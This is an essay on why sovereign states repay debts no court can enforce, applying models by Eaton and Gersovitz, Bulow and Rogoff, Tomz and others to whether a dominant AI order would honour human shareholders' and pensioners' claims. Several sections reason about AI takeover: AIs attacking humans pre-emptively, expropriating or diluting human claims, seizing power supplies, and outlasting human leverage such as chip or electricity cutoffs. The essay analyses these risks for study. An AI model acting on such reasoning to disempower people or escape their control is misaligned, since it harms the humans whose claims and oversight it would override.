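# Why sovereigns repay debts no court can enforce, and what that implies for human claims on AI

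## Debts no court can enforce, and what humans might be owed by AI

Sovereign debt is money owed by a debtor that no higher authority can force to pay, today a state and in earlier centuries often a monarch. Most sovereigns pay most of the time anyway, and economists have argued for more than forty years about why. If AI systems come to run most of the economy and humans lose the means to coerce them, human shareholders, pensioners and recipients of public dividends will also depend on a debtor that no court can compel. For two centuries, states have paid foreigners they could have ignored, which is imperfect evidence about whether AI systems would pay humans.

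### Why a court judgment collects so little

A government bond is a promise to make fixed payments on fixed dates. An investor who buys a ten-year bond with a face value of $1,000 and a 5 percent coupon pays about $1,000, receives $50 a year, and gets the $1,000 back at the end. The price depends on whether lenders expect the government to keep its promise. *Empirical Research on Sovereign Debt and Default* (Tomz and Wright, 2013) organises its survey around a standard model in which a bond that promises one dollar next year sells for (1 − p)/(1 + r), where p is the probability of default and r is the rate at which lenders discount the future. If r is 3 percent, a government certain to pay gets 97 cents for its promise, while a government with a one-in-ten chance of paying nothing gets 87 cents.

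Governments usually repay debts that fall due by borrowing again, rather than from savings. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 78 percent of member governments' 2026 borrowing goes to refinancing old debt, according to Format Research's summary of an OECD report, *Rapporto sul debito globale 2026 OCSE* (2026).

If a company refuses to pay its debts, its creditors can sue, and a court can make it hand over assets, restructure its debts or, in the extreme case, shut down. A state's creditors have much weaker tools, and *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default* (Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer, 2009) explains why. Most of a state's assets are inside its own borders, and it cannot credibly promise to hand them over after a default. The law also protects some of its assets abroad.

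Under the absolute form of sovereign immunity, which prevailed through the nineteenth century and the first half of the twentieth, no foreign court could hear a suit against a state without that state's consent. The reasoning was that nations are equals under international law, and one equal may not judge another in its own courts. An unpaid creditor could only turn to the defaulting country's courts or try to persuade his own government to apply pressure.

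Sovereigns have since mostly lost their immunity from suit, and a bondholder can now sue a foreign state in New York and win. In the 1950s the US government grew uneasy about granting immunity to Soviet state companies doing business in America, and began to favour a restrictive doctrine, which withholds immunity from commercial activity. Congress wrote the doctrine into law in the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, and Britain followed in 1978. American courts have confirmed that issuing bonds is a commercial activity, and bond contracts routinely waive whatever immunity is left.

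A creditor with a valid judgment still has very little to seize. Central bank reserves, an obvious target, are typically immune from seizure. Governments have also placed assets with the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland, a bank for central banks that has its own legal protections. Argentina's most stubborn creditors did collect more than $10 billion, according to the Kiel Institute, but only after a 15-year legal battle.

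### The repayment condition

A debtor that cares only about its own interest seems better off not repaying, since it already has the lender's money. *Enough Potential Repudiation* (Gelpern and Panizza, 2022) traces the modern form of the problem to a 1981 model by the economists Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz. In that model, creditors have no legal rights, and a sovereign repays only if it thinks defaulting would leave it worse off.

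The condition fits on one line. Let S be what the debtor saves by defaulting today, L₀ the loss it suffers at once, and L₁, L₂ and so on the losses in each later year. Let d be the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that the debtor gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. The debtor pays if

S < L₀ + dL₁ + d²L₂ + d³L₃ + …

Suppose a government could save 100 by defaulting, but default would cost it 6 a year for ever, starting next year. The right-hand side comes to 6d/(1 − d). A patient government, with d at 0.95, values those losses at 114 and pays. A less patient one, with d at 0.90, values the same losses at 54 and defaults.

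The condition does not include what the creditor deserves. Creditors matter only through the losses, either because they can cause some of them or because others will react to how the debtor treated them. A debtor of this kind gives nothing to a creditor who can't cause losses and whose treatment nobody else will react to.

Governments borrow much more than the simple theory can support. Tomz and Wright report that when economists simulate the standard model, it rarely produces debts above 10 percent of national income. The external debts of 72 low- and middle-income countries peaked at around 40 percent in 1987. More elaborate models come closer to that figure. It seems likelier that default harms sovereigns in some way the simple model leaves out than that lenders were foolish for a very long time.

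### Default is common and repudiation is rare

Tomz and Wright counted 248 defaults on foreign private creditors by 107 sovereigns from 1820 to about 2012. They define default as failure to pay a debt on its original terms, in part or in full. A borrower's chance of falling into default in any one year was only 1.7 percent, but the median default lasted six and a half years, and debtors spent 18 percent of the whole period in default. Ecuador and Honduras have each spent more than 120 years in default. Defaults also come in waves, with at least 30 percent of the world's debtor countries in default at the same time in the 1820s, in the 1870s, in the Great Depression and in the 1980s.

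The number of defaults depends on how default is defined. Mexico's debt troubles in the 1980s count as one long default in this dataset and as 23 separate ones in another. Greece had missed no payment in 2012 when its creditors accepted new terms that cost them about 65 percent of the value of their claims, but the rating agencies still called it a default. That seems right, because a creditor who agrees to a loss to avoid a worse outcome has still lost money.

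In a restructuring, a government swaps old debt for new debt on different terms. Economists call the share of a claim's value that creditors lose the haircut. *Sovereign Haircuts* (Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) measures it for 327 restructurings since 1815. The average haircut was around 45 percent and barely changed over two centuries. About half of the deals only gave the government more time to pay, without cutting the debt's face value.

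Only ten of the 327 cases were outright repudiations, in which a government refuses to recognise a debt at all, and hardly any of the ten involved a settled government repudiating its own borrowing. Lenin, Mao and Castro cancelled the foreign debts of Russia, China and Cuba. New or restored regimes in Spain, Portugal and Mexico voided debts that their defeated rivals had taken on. Nobody paid the debts of Latvia and Lithuania after the Soviet annexation, and repudiation also followed the break-up of the Ottoman Empire. The exception is the Dominican Republic, whose parliament declared a debt illegitimate in 1872.

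So in nine cases out of ten, the borrower had lost power by the time someone refused to pay. Graf von Luckner and colleagues write about bonds and draw no lesson for AI, but the pattern is worrying for anyone who hopes to keep a claim through an AI transition, because an AI order that displaced human governments would resemble Lenin's Russia more than Greece in 2012.

### What humans might be owed

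In the AI case, the debtor is a dominant AI order, meaning one AI, or a society of AIs, that humans can no longer coerce. The creditors are humans, who hold human claims, which are anything they own or are owed whose value depends on AI systems continuing to honour it. The debtor could default by expropriation, non-payment, or dilution, which means issuing new claims until the old ones are worth little. A government that borrows in its own currency can do something similar by reducing the currency's value, without ever missing a payment.

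Few writers on AI explicitly make the comparison with sovereign debt. Most argue about property rights or redistribution, and treating their cases as debts is an inference from the economics.

People already hold ordinary financial claims on AI companies. Many own shares, directly or through a fund, and Format Research gives a forecast that nine major AI companies will issue $1.2 trillion of bonds between 2026 and 2030. For now, courts would enforce these claims as they would those on any other company, so the comparison with sovereigns applies only if courts lose that power. The value of a funded pension depends on what the fund's shares and bonds pay out, while a state pension depends on what the state can tax, which in a heavily automated economy would mostly be the output of machines.

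Then there are claims that governments have yet to create. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, sort the main proposals for sharing out wealth once AI and robots can do nearly all work. They rank them by how much control over capital each would give to citizens:

- Philanthropy gives citizens none.
- A universal basic income, paid in cash by the government, leaves them with a vote and little else.
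- Under a sovereign wealth fund the state owns shares and passes on the dividends.
- Universal basic capital puts the shares in citizens' own hands.
- At the far end, citizens would own physical equipment fitted with a "kill switch" that lets them shut it down or destroy it.

Trammell and Ho admit that the kill switch sounds cartoonish, but they use it to illustrate the principle that people could switch off capital as strikers withhold their labour. In the terms of the debt literature, their ranking is roughly by leverage, meaning what one party can withhold from another or the loss it can inflict.

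Trammell and Ho are not convinced that leverage is necessary. Rich countries already make large transfers to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, and they see no fundamental reason such transfers couldn't continue indefinitely. On their account, the rich enforce the arrangement on one another, since each pays taxes that support a legal system which punishes the others for cheating. But the elderly are a weak example of people supported without leverage, because they vote and most taxpayers expect to be old one day. In all of these proposals, moreover, the payer is a human state or a class of human owners. If the payer were a dominant AI order instead, voting may give people no leverage.

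The most extravagant claims are to resources that nobody has reached yet. Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* (2026), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues against the idea that shares in OpenAI will one day be tradable for moons and galaxies. In Lermen's view, property rights are entries in government databases backed by somebody's power, and a far stronger party takes what it wants, as the Spanish took the Aztecs' gold. Even an AI that nominally respected contracts could find a way to get people to sign everything away, which would repeat the Greek case, where creditors signed off on the default. Lermen also argues that an AI that really cared about humanity's interests would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it arrived.

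The blogger Scott Alexander replied in the comments that property surviving is one of many possible scenarios. He agrees that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. But he says an AI that follows its company's written specification might let the new economy grow out of the old one, with money still worth something. The two are partly talking about different debtors. Alexander's AI pays because its makers built it to follow instructions. The repayment condition matters instead for an AI order that weighs costs and benefits on its own account.

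### Where the comparison strains

A lender who has lost money to a sovereign can refuse it the next loan, and sovereigns need new loans often because so much of their borrowing refinances old debt. Many human claims on AI would instead be inherited ownership. Someone who bought shares in 2026 has already paid and has nothing more to withhold from the AI order that later runs the company. This is partly a matter of timing, because AI companies are now raising enormous sums from human investors, who can still withhold their money.

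States also live among other states of similar strength. Even when sovereign immunity was absolute, a creditor could turn to his own government, which might be as strong as the debtor state. Humans facing a dominant AI order would have no such protector. If the order is a society of AIs, its members might well respect one another's property, but Lermen expects them to leave humans out of their agreements.

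A state's people also need what trade brings. In the Eaton–Gersovitz model, a country borrows to keep its people's consumption steady when its income varies from year to year, and after a default they have to live on whatever the country produces that year. An AI order that ran its own mines, factories and power stations might have no comparable need, or it might need things from humans that don't appear in trade statistics.

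Being hard to coerce does not by itself make a debtor default, though all of this makes an AI order look like a worse risk than a state. Gelpern and Panizza point out that rich governments have all the immunities of poor ones and still borrow on a massive scale under their own laws, with almost no clauses protecting the lender. They suggest looking at a sovereign's authority as well as its immunity. A state that writes the rules of its own markets can break promises, but it also has an unusual capacity to raise money and avoid default. A dominant AI order would have plenty of authority, but it is less clear that it would have any use for human lenders.

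Economists disagree about which losses from default lead sovereigns to repay. Sovereigns may repay so that they can borrow again, or because creditors or their governments can hurt them. Default may do the most damage at home, to the banks, firms and citizens that depend on the government's credit. Or it may cost a sovereign the trust of everyone it deals with, not only lenders. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi reasons similarly that AIs that owned property and had come to rely on the property system would not steal from humans, because theft would undermine the whole system.

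## The view that sovereigns repay so that they can borrow again

A government that refuses to pay this year may want a loan next year, and lenders may turn it away. Much of the modern theory of sovereign debt is based on that threat. The threat can work without courts or warships, as long as the government expects to need another loan and lenders remember that it refused to pay.

### Credit as insurance against bad years

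Many countries' incomes vary from year to year because harvests fail and export prices fluctuate. *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1981) gives the example of a country that borrows after a crop failure and repays when harvests are good. Extra money matters more to people who are short of food than to people who have plenty, so the country can be better off even after paying interest. It repays so that it can borrow again if another crop fails.

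Countries also borrow for other reasons. A country that expects to grow may want to spend some of its future income early, and one with little capital can invest the money at a return above the interest rate. But these motives give a country less reason to repay. If it plans to borrow for a while and then never again, it will default as soon as its payments exceed its new loans. Rational lenders foresee this and never lend to it. Eaton and Gersovitz see a milder form of this problem in fast-growing countries, which may not expect to borrow again after they repay.

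By the same reasoning, an AI order that had needed human capital only to build its first data centers and factories would be a poor credit risk, because, like any one-time borrower, it would have little reason to repay, however much it had raised.

### How much a country can safely owe

In the simplest version of the model, income alternates predictably between low and high, and a country that defaults can never borrow again. The gain from defaulting grows with the debt, while the loss from exclusion stays the same. Well-informed lenders will therefore not lend beyond the maximum safe debt, at which the two are equal. No country defaults in this version, but the possibility of default still harms countries that would gladly borrow more and repay it, because they cannot guarantee that they will. Eaton and Gersovitz point out that banks do set such ceilings. Morgan Guaranty, an American bank,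 introduced limits for each country in the late 1960s.

The ceiling follows from the repayment condition. Let v be what access to credit is worth to the country each year. If exclusion starts next year and lasts for ever, it costs

vd + vd² + vd³ + … = vd/(1 − d)

With v at 2 and d at 0.95, the ceiling is 38. If lenders resume lending after five years, only the first five terms count and the ceiling falls to about 8.6. If access is worth 0.1 a year, the ceiling is 1.9 even when exclusion is permanent.

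The size of a country's income swings can give a rough estimate of v. Suppose its income alternates between 80 and 120, and losing a given percentage of income hurts people equally whether they are rich or poor. A steady income of 98 would then be about as good for them. Ignoring interest, borrowing and repaying could give them a steady 100, so access to credit is worth about 2 a year. The table repeats the calculation for steadier incomes, again with d at 0.95. Average annual income is 100, so the ceilings are also percentages of it.

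| Income alternates between | Yearly value of access (v) | Ceiling if exclusion is permanent | Ceiling if exclusion lasts five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 120 | 2.0 | 38 | 8.6 |
| 90 and 110 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 2.1 |
| 95.5 and 104.5 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

Halving the swings in income lowers the ceiling on debt by about three quarters. In 1987, poorer countries had debts of around 40 percent of income. By this arithmetic, debts that large are possible only if income swings 20 percent either side of its average and lenders never again lend to a country that has defaulted. National incomes are usually much steadier than that, which helps to explain why economists' simulations produce so much less debt than countries actually owe.

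In practice, incomes are also unpredictable. Volatility makes credit more valuable, but it also makes a run of bad years more likely, and a country is most tempted to default when it is poor. Lenders can respond by keeping their loans small or by charging a premium to cover the defaults they expect.

The theory is strongest when a country desperately needs credit. Eaton and Gersovitz imagine a country where bad years bring mass starvation, and conclude that lenders could safely offer it almost any amount. The theory is much weaker if a defaulter can still save for bad years. Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff raised this objection, and Kehoe and Cole (1997) start from it in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*. Exclusion from borrowing may also be brief. In *Beyond Market Exclusion*, Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025) put its median length at nine months.

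### What lenders learn from a borrower's record

A single lender has no obvious reason to refuse a defaulter that offers a good rate. If exclusion is a punishment that all lenders have to maintain together, each can profit by lending anyway. Eaton and Gersovitz mention that the United States had trouble enforcing a credit embargo against Chile between 1970 and 1972.

The political scientist Michael Tomz argues in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), a study of three centuries of lending, that lenders refuse a defaulter because they expect to lose money on it, so they don't need to coordinate. They cannot directly observe how willing a government is to pay, so they infer it from what the government does and the conditions it faces. Tomz distinguishes three types of borrower. Stalwarts pay in good times and bad, fair-weathers pay only in good times, and lemons may default even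 when they could easily pay.

Lenders don't know at first which type a new borrower is, so they charge it a higher interest rate. After that, they change their minds mainly when the government does something they didn't expect. They learn little when it pays during a boom, since a fair-weather borrower would have paid too. If it keeps paying through a slump, they begin to think it may be a stalwart. If it defaults during a boom, they suspect it is a lemon.

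Interest rates in 1872 fit this account well, because countries with good repayment records borrowed at much lower rates. In Tomz's figures for 30 sovereign borrowers, summarised by Tomz and Wright, those countries paid around 5.5 percent. New borrowers and countries that had defaulted in the more distant past paid over 8 percent, and recent defaulters faced rates above 25 percent. Significant differences remained after Tomz allowed for the countries' debts and export earnings. If lenders wanted an expected return of 3 percent and assumed that a defaulter would pay nothing, those rates would correspond to yearly default risks of roughly 2, 5 and 18 percent.

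Defaulters also struggled to borrow at any price. Tomz found that of 16 governments that defaulted between 1820 and 1870, only Greece borrowed while still in default. Greece stopped paying in 1826 and got a new loan in 1833, but only after Britain, France and Russia had guaranteed the loan, so the lenders were presumably trusting the guarantors.

Tomz found little evidence that creditors colluded to deny defaulters loans, or that they relied on trade sanctions or force. Other economists' work on returns supports this. If lenders had been punishing defaulters with high interest rates, they should have earned more than the risk justified. Tomz and Wright cite one study of sovereign debt from 1850 to 1983 that found no sign of higher returns, and another that found emerging-market debt earned about the same as US government bonds between 1970 and 2000. These findings make the future-credit explanation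 more plausible, because it no longer depends on thousands of bondholders sticking to a boycott.

Marc Flandreau and Juan Flores offer a rival reading of the early evidence in *Bonds and Brands* (2009). They argue that investors knew very little about foreign governments and relied on the reputations of the banks that sold the bonds. A country that sold its bonds through a famous bank got a better price. But a bank that wanted to protect its reputation had to judge governments itself, so a bad payer would still have found credit harder to get.

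A more serious difficulty is that a high interest rate does not deter a government that does not intend to pay it. Eaton and Gersovitz themselves point out that lending to a defaulter at a higher rate just gives it more money to default on. The rates Tomz found would worry a government that expected to borrow and repay for many years, though the worry may be modest. Gill notes in *Rethinking sovereign default* that the effect of default on borrowing costs seems to fade quickly and that some policymakers appear not to care about it.

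Tomz's reasoning about governments suggests that humans could learn little from an AI company paying its shareholders today. A court would force it to pay, so a trustworthy AI and an untrustworthy one would both pay, much as stalwarts and fair-weathers both pay in a boom. Humans would learn more from watching AI systems keep promises that they could safely have broken. Humans would need to see this before the systems became dominant, and the systems would have to believe that nobody could punish them.

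### Trade as an AI's reason to respect property

The closest argument about AI, in Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), concerns preventing violence rather than honouring debts. Under present law, an AI system is property. It cannot own anything or enforce a contract, and its owner can delete it. Salib and Goldstein worry about AI systems of roughly human ability whose goals conflict with their owners'. Such a system would have a strong reason to disempower humans before they shut it down, and humans would have a strong reason to act first.

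They model this as a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs, with illustrative payoffs. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, because the fighting destroys much of what they are fighting over. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

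Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue over harms done to them. An AI might then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. Courts can enforce small bargains of this kind, but not a grand treaty against attacking, because a successful attack might leave no courts. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side and trade can continue indefinitely, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking.

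This is very close to Eaton and Gersovitz's argument, with trade in place of credit. But Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and their footnote saying that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed is too optimistic. If the future counts for less each year, the value of even an endless series of exchanges has an upper limit. With d at 0.95 a year, one exchange a day adds up to about 21,000, well above the 5,000 from attacking. One exchange a week adds up to only about 3,000, however long the trade continues. Salib and Goldstein stress that the numbers are only schematic. The result depends on how much trade brings in each year compared with what an attacker could seize, and v plays the same part in the debt model.

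Trade also makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the final version of Salib and Goldstein's game, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, getting 1,000 instead of nothing, so each side needs some confidence that the other won't attack. They cite encouraging evidence from human conflicts, including a randomised trial in which Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is weaker when applied to a party that might be able to manage without the other.

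This argument assumes that humans will have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they might, even once AIs are better at every task. Their example is a tax lawyer who bills clients $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She saves money by paying an accountant $300 to do it, even though the accountant takes twice as long, because she can earn $500 in the half hour she frees up. An AI that was short of computer chips might likewise hire humans to look after its servers, because humans don't need chips to do the work.

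But humans need energy to live. If the AI were short of energy, feeding and housing human workers would use up the resource it most needed. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Selling land or minerals to the AI would only postpone the problem, because humans would eventually run out of things it would buy.

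Salib and Goldstein make an exception for AIs powerful enough to overwhelm humanity reliably. Such systems might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them, in which case contract rights would protect nobody. Salib and Goldstein don't assume that this would be true of every superintelligent AI, since some might still gain from trade. But fear of retaliation could do little to restrain dominant AIs, so the argument would depend almost entirely on what humans could still offer them.

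Even an AI order that valued trade with humans might not honour their older claims. Salib and Goldstein doubt that a bare right not to be shut down would protect AIs for long, partly because one side's gain from it is roughly the other's loss. By that logic, a dividend on a share bought decades earlier is also fragile. Suppose an AI order pays human shareholders 5 a year for ever, and trade with humans is worth 2 a year to it. If it stopped paying, it would save 5 a year and lose at most 2 a year in trade. Being more patient would not change this, because the savings and the losses would both continue indefinitely.

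An AI that stopped paying shareholders might not lose any of its trade with humans, because it could go on hiring human workers unless they refused to deal with it. Tomz's lenders have a selfish reason to refuse a defaulter, since they must hand over their money first and may not get it back, but a worker whom the AI pays in advance doesn't take that risk.

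## The view that sovereigns repay because creditors can hurt them

A creditor with no more loans to offer may still be able to harm a debtor that stops paying. Economists use the term "direct sanction" for a loss that creditors or their governments impose on a defaulter by seizing its assets, obstructing its trade or, in earlier times, sending warships. Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, argue that sovereigns repay mainly to avoid such losses.

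At the time, Latin American governments were repeatedly renegotiating their loans from Western banks. A country that repudiated those loans would have to ship its goods by roundabout routes, because creditors could ask foreign courts to seize any cargo it still owned. It would also lose the short-term credit that its importers and exporters rely on. Peruvian officials thought that getting around these obstacles would cost 10 to 15 percent of the value of Peru's trade. Mexico's finance minister, Jesús Silva Herzog, said his government had considered refusing to pay, but that this made no sense for a country that imported 30 percent of its food.

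### Why creditors threaten more than they punish

Suppose a country's exports are worth 125 a year abroad, and its creditors can make it lose a tenth of that, 12.5, by trying to seize its cargoes through foreign courts. The creditors might collect only 5 of that, and the other 7.5 would go on lawyers, detours and middlemen. If the country pays them 10 to leave its cargoes alone, it is better off by 2.5 and they are better off by 5. Any payment between 5 and 12.5 is better for both sides than a fight, so they make a deal and the creditors don't disrupt the country's trade.

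In Bulow and Rogoff's model, the two sides always settle at once and nobody imposes a sanction. Real defaults last for years, which Bulow and Rogoff could explain only by dropping their assumption that each side knows everything about the other. The theory is also hard to test, because sanctions would be rare whether they worked perfectly as threats or didn't matter at all.

A threat works only if the debtor believes its creditors would carry it out. If seizing cargoes cost the creditors more than they recovered, the country could ignore the threat, and the creditors would, in Bulow and Rogoff's words, "not be paid a peso". But a lawsuit that recovers little can still be worth bringing if it is enough of a nuisance to make the country settle.

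The size of the payment depends partly on which side loses less by waiting. Bulow and Rogoff imagine bananas sitting in port while the country and its banks take turns making offers. Delay hurts the country because the bananas rot and its leaders want to spend now, and it hurts the banks because they could be investing elsewhere. If the country loses 25 percent a year by waiting and the banks lose 15 percent, the banks get 25/(25 + 15), or 62.5 percent, of the export revenue.

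That is the most the banks can get, and they usually get less because the country has alternatives to a deal. It can ship its goods without a deal and accept the losses, or consume them at home. In the first example, shipping without a deal costs only 10 percent of revenue, so the banks cannot get more than 10 percent. Bargaining helps the debtor most when sanctions would be devastating. Creditors who could destroy 70 percent of a country's export revenue would collect only 62.5 percent if the country badly needed to trade, and a harsher threat would not get them more.

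The country can also renegotiate any agreement later, so both sides care mainly about this year's payment. If the country owes 400 but creditors can extract only 250 by threats, the last 150 is worthless to them, and cancelling 50 of it would not help the country. In July 1987 buyers were offering 47 cents on the dollar for loans to Argentina and 11 cents for loans to Peru.

### A ceiling that depends on the gains from trade

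Let s be the share of export revenue that a country loses in default, P the price of its exports abroad relative to their value at home, y its yearly output and r the interest rate. Its debt cannot exceed

min(s, (P − 1)/P) × P × y / r

P × y is what the country earns if it exports everything, and (P − 1)/P is the share of those earnings it would give up by consuming its output at home. The country will never pay more than it would lose under the less harmful of its two alternatives. Dividing by r turns a yearly payment into a lump sum. The table uses s = 0.1, y = 100 and r = 0.05.

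| Price abroad (P) | Yearly cost of shipping without a deal | Yearly cost of not trading | Ceiling on debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 12.5 | 25 | 250 |
| 1.02 | 10.2 | 2 | 40 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the country has no reason to trade. Creditors could still seize a tenth of anything it shipped, but it can choose to ship nothing, so no threat to its trade can make it pay.

Unlike the theory that sovereigns repay to protect their credit, this one does not require the debtor to want another loan. A country that knows it will never borrow again still pays this year to get this year's goods to market, so the theory better fits inherited human claims on AI. But the payments last only as long as the threat does. If the creditors in the first row could threaten the country's trade for only ten more years, the ceiling would fall from 250 to about 97.

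Growth raises the ceiling. In the first row, output growth of 3 percent a year would raise it to 625. An AI economy might grow much faster than that, but this would help human creditors only if its gains from trading with humans grew too. An AI order that made more and more of what it needed would move down the table, however rich it became.

### Gunboats and foreign tax collectors

Trade tends to fall after a default, but economists doubt that creditors' sanctions are the reason. Before the First World War, some creditors had help from their governments' navies. *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment* (Mitchener and Weidenmier, 2005) uses "supersanction" to mean military pressure on a defaulter or foreign control of its finances, and counts 12 among the 43 defaults between 1870 and 1913. In another six cases, private creditors took over assets such as railways or public land.

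In Egypt, for example, foreign debt quadrupled in less than twenty years under the ruler Ismail, and the country defaulted in 1876. Britain took control of Egypt in 1882 and ran its finances until the First World War. Within about a decade, Egypt's debt had fallen from ten times its tax revenue to five times, and it could borrow at roughly half its previous interest rate. In Turkey, a council representing foreign bondholders collected some of the taxes from 1881. Greece had to accept foreign financial control in 1898, after losing a war with Turkey.

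The countries in Mitchener and Weidenmier's sample were in default nearly 47 percent of the time before foreign powers intervened, and almost never afterwards. The gap between their bond yields and those of British government bonds narrowed by about eight percentage points. Mitchener and Weidenmier admit that they cannot observe what these countries would have done without intervention, but think it unlikely that so many habitual defaulters would have reformed by themselves.

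Still, Egypt's record after 1882 is weak evidence of why a sovereign chooses to pay, because British officials were making the decisions. The better evidence of fear comes from countries that no foreign power had yet taken over. In 1904 President Theodore Roosevelt announced that the United States would police its neighbours in Central America and the Caribbean, including their debts. Mitchener and Weidenmier found in *Empire, Public Goods, and the Roosevelt Corollary* (2004) that the average price of bonds from countries in the American sphere of influence rose by 74 percent in the year after his announcement.

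Ahmed, Alfaro and Maurer (2010), in *Lawsuits and Empire*, find that this confidence lasted until the late 1920s. Bonds from Brazil and Argentina, countries beyond Washington's reach, did not show the same pattern. But American control did not guarantee payment. In October 1931, during the Depression, the American administrators of the Dominican Republic's finances let the country default.

Michael Tomz, whose theory that sovereigns repay to protect their reputations is the main rival to this one, thinks historians have exaggerated the role of force. The most famous case is Venezuela, whose ports Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded in 1902. Venezuela had stopped paying its bonds, but a revolution had also destroyed a lot of foreign property, and Tomz argues that the blockade was about compensation for such damage. According to Tomz and Wright, he also found that investors lent to countries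 they had no chance of coercing, and that debtors repaid militarily strong creditors no more often than weak ones.

That last finding is very hard to reconcile with the idea that sovereigns generally repay because they fear force. Even by Mitchener and Weidenmier's count, more than two thirds of defaults led to no supersanction, and the great powers typically intervened where they had their own strategic interests. Force seems to have worked where they used it, but its use was too selective to explain why most sovereigns paid.

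A debtor may also fear losing something that only its creditors can supply. The Confederacy, the breakaway government of the American South, was still paying interest on its English bonds in March 1865, weeks before its capital fell, when concern for its future credit can hardly have been the reason. Weidenmier (2004) reports in *Gunboats, Reputation, and Sovereign Repayment* that it had issued the bonds largely to settle debts with gun contractors who had cut off its credit. But the bonds covered less than 2 percent of the Confederacy's spending, and Weidenmier concludes that sanctions of this kind can support only a small amount of lending.

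### Lawsuits and the Argentine cases

International law now forbids states to collect debts by force, and creditors go to court instead. Few of a state's assets can be seized, so a judgment is useful mainly for disrupting the state's foreign trade and borrowing, as Weidemaier and Gulati explain in *Sovereign Debt and the “Contracts Matter” Hypothesis*.

*Sovereign defaults in court* (Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein, 2018) identifies 158 such disputes in American and British courts or before arbitrators between 1976 and 2010, involving 34 defaulting governments. Fewer than a tenth of debt crises led to a lawsuit in the 1980s, but about half did by the 2000s. Hedge funds brought most of the newer cases. They bought defaulted debt cheaply, refused the terms that other creditors had accepted, and sued for the full amount. Creditors who refuse such terms are called holdouts.

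In years when creditors were suing a government and trying to seize its assets, its borrowing abroad fell almost to zero. Between 2000 and 2010, no government facing such a suit in London or New York sold a bond in that city. Foreign investors went on lending to companies in the same countries, which suggests that the lawsuits caused some of the fall, and that creditors weren't just suing governments nobody would lend to anyway. Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein (2015), in *What Explains Sovereign Debt Litigation?*, also found that creditors were more likely to sue countries with open economies. Bulow and Rogoff's theory would predict this, since those countries have more trade to lose.

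Ahmed and colleagues, by contrast, found that most of the successful lawsuits they studied, from 1994 to 2007, had no effect on Latin American bond yields. The two findings are compatible, since a suit can keep one government out of the market without making investors feel safer about its neighbours. Their data also end before the most powerful court order, which came in Argentina's case.

Argentina defaulted in 2001 and later gave most of its bondholders new bonds worth much less than the old ones. A hedge fund subsidiary called NML Capital held out. Argentina's creditors tried to seize a naval ship and dinosaur fossils on exhibition in Europe, mostly without success. Then a New York court ruled that Argentina could not pay the holders of its new bonds unless it paid NML too, and in 2012 it extended the order to everyone who helped process the payments. Argentina could no longer pay through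 its American bank, Bank of New York Mellon, and defaulted on the new bonds in July 2014. A new government settled with the holdouts in 2016.

In *Why do countries repay their debts?*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Bulow and Rogoff point out that investors' expectations of an Argentine default jumped when the courts unexpectedly sided with the holdouts, which should not have happened if only reputation mattered. The ruling is an awkward example of enforcement, though, because in the short run it stopped payments to creditors who had already compromised. Greece is a cleaner example. In 2012 it imposed heavy losses on bonds governed by Greek law but kept paying holdouts with foreign-law bonds in full. Greece's reputation was the same in both cases, and only the creditors' legal position differed.

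Argentina's more recent cases have gone in its favor. In 2023 a New York judge ordered it to pay more than $16 billion over its 2012 seizure of the oil company YPF. The claimants were former shareholders rather than bondholders, so their position is closer to that of humans who own shares in AI companies. An appeals court reversed the judgment in March 2026, according to Punto Biz's *Juicio YPF* (2026), and the claimants asked the US Supreme Court to intervene. The trial judge has since closed the case, according to MercoPress's *Argentina awaits the Supreme Court after the YPF case is closed* (2026). By early December Argentina had asked the Supreme Court not to hear the case, according to La Prensa's *YPF* (2026).

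Bondholders have had mixed results. The Supreme Court declined in 2026 to hear bondholders' claims of over $30 million against Argentina, according to Law360's *High Court Won't Consider $30M Argentine Bondholder Claim*. That same year, the Second Circuit, which had ruled for Argentina over YPF, refused to let Venezuela use Venezuelan law to block claims on nearly $3 billion of defaulted bonds, according to Law360's *2nd Circuit Rejects Venezuela's Bid To Void $3B In Bonds*.

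### What humans could still withhold from AI systems

None of these economists is writing about AI. Applying their reasoning to human claims on AI systems means asking, for each possible sanction, whether the systems would lose something they still needed and whether humans would actually impose it.

Humans could stop supplying chips. AI systems run on specialised chips that eventually wear out, so whoever controls the factories has some hold over them. This works only if the AI systems have no factories of their own and the human producers all refuse to sell, even though any country or company that kept selling could charge a very high price. It would also work slowly. An AI order with several years' worth of chips in store could wait, and in Bulow and Rogoff's model the side that can wait gets the better deal.

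Cutting off electricity would work much faster, provided that humans controlled the power stations and the data centers had no supply of their own. But if AI systems were by then running hospitals, food distribution and payments, a blackout would hurt people at once, and humans might be unwilling to impose one. The AIs might reasonably conclude that humans would give in first, in which case the threat would give them no reason to pay.

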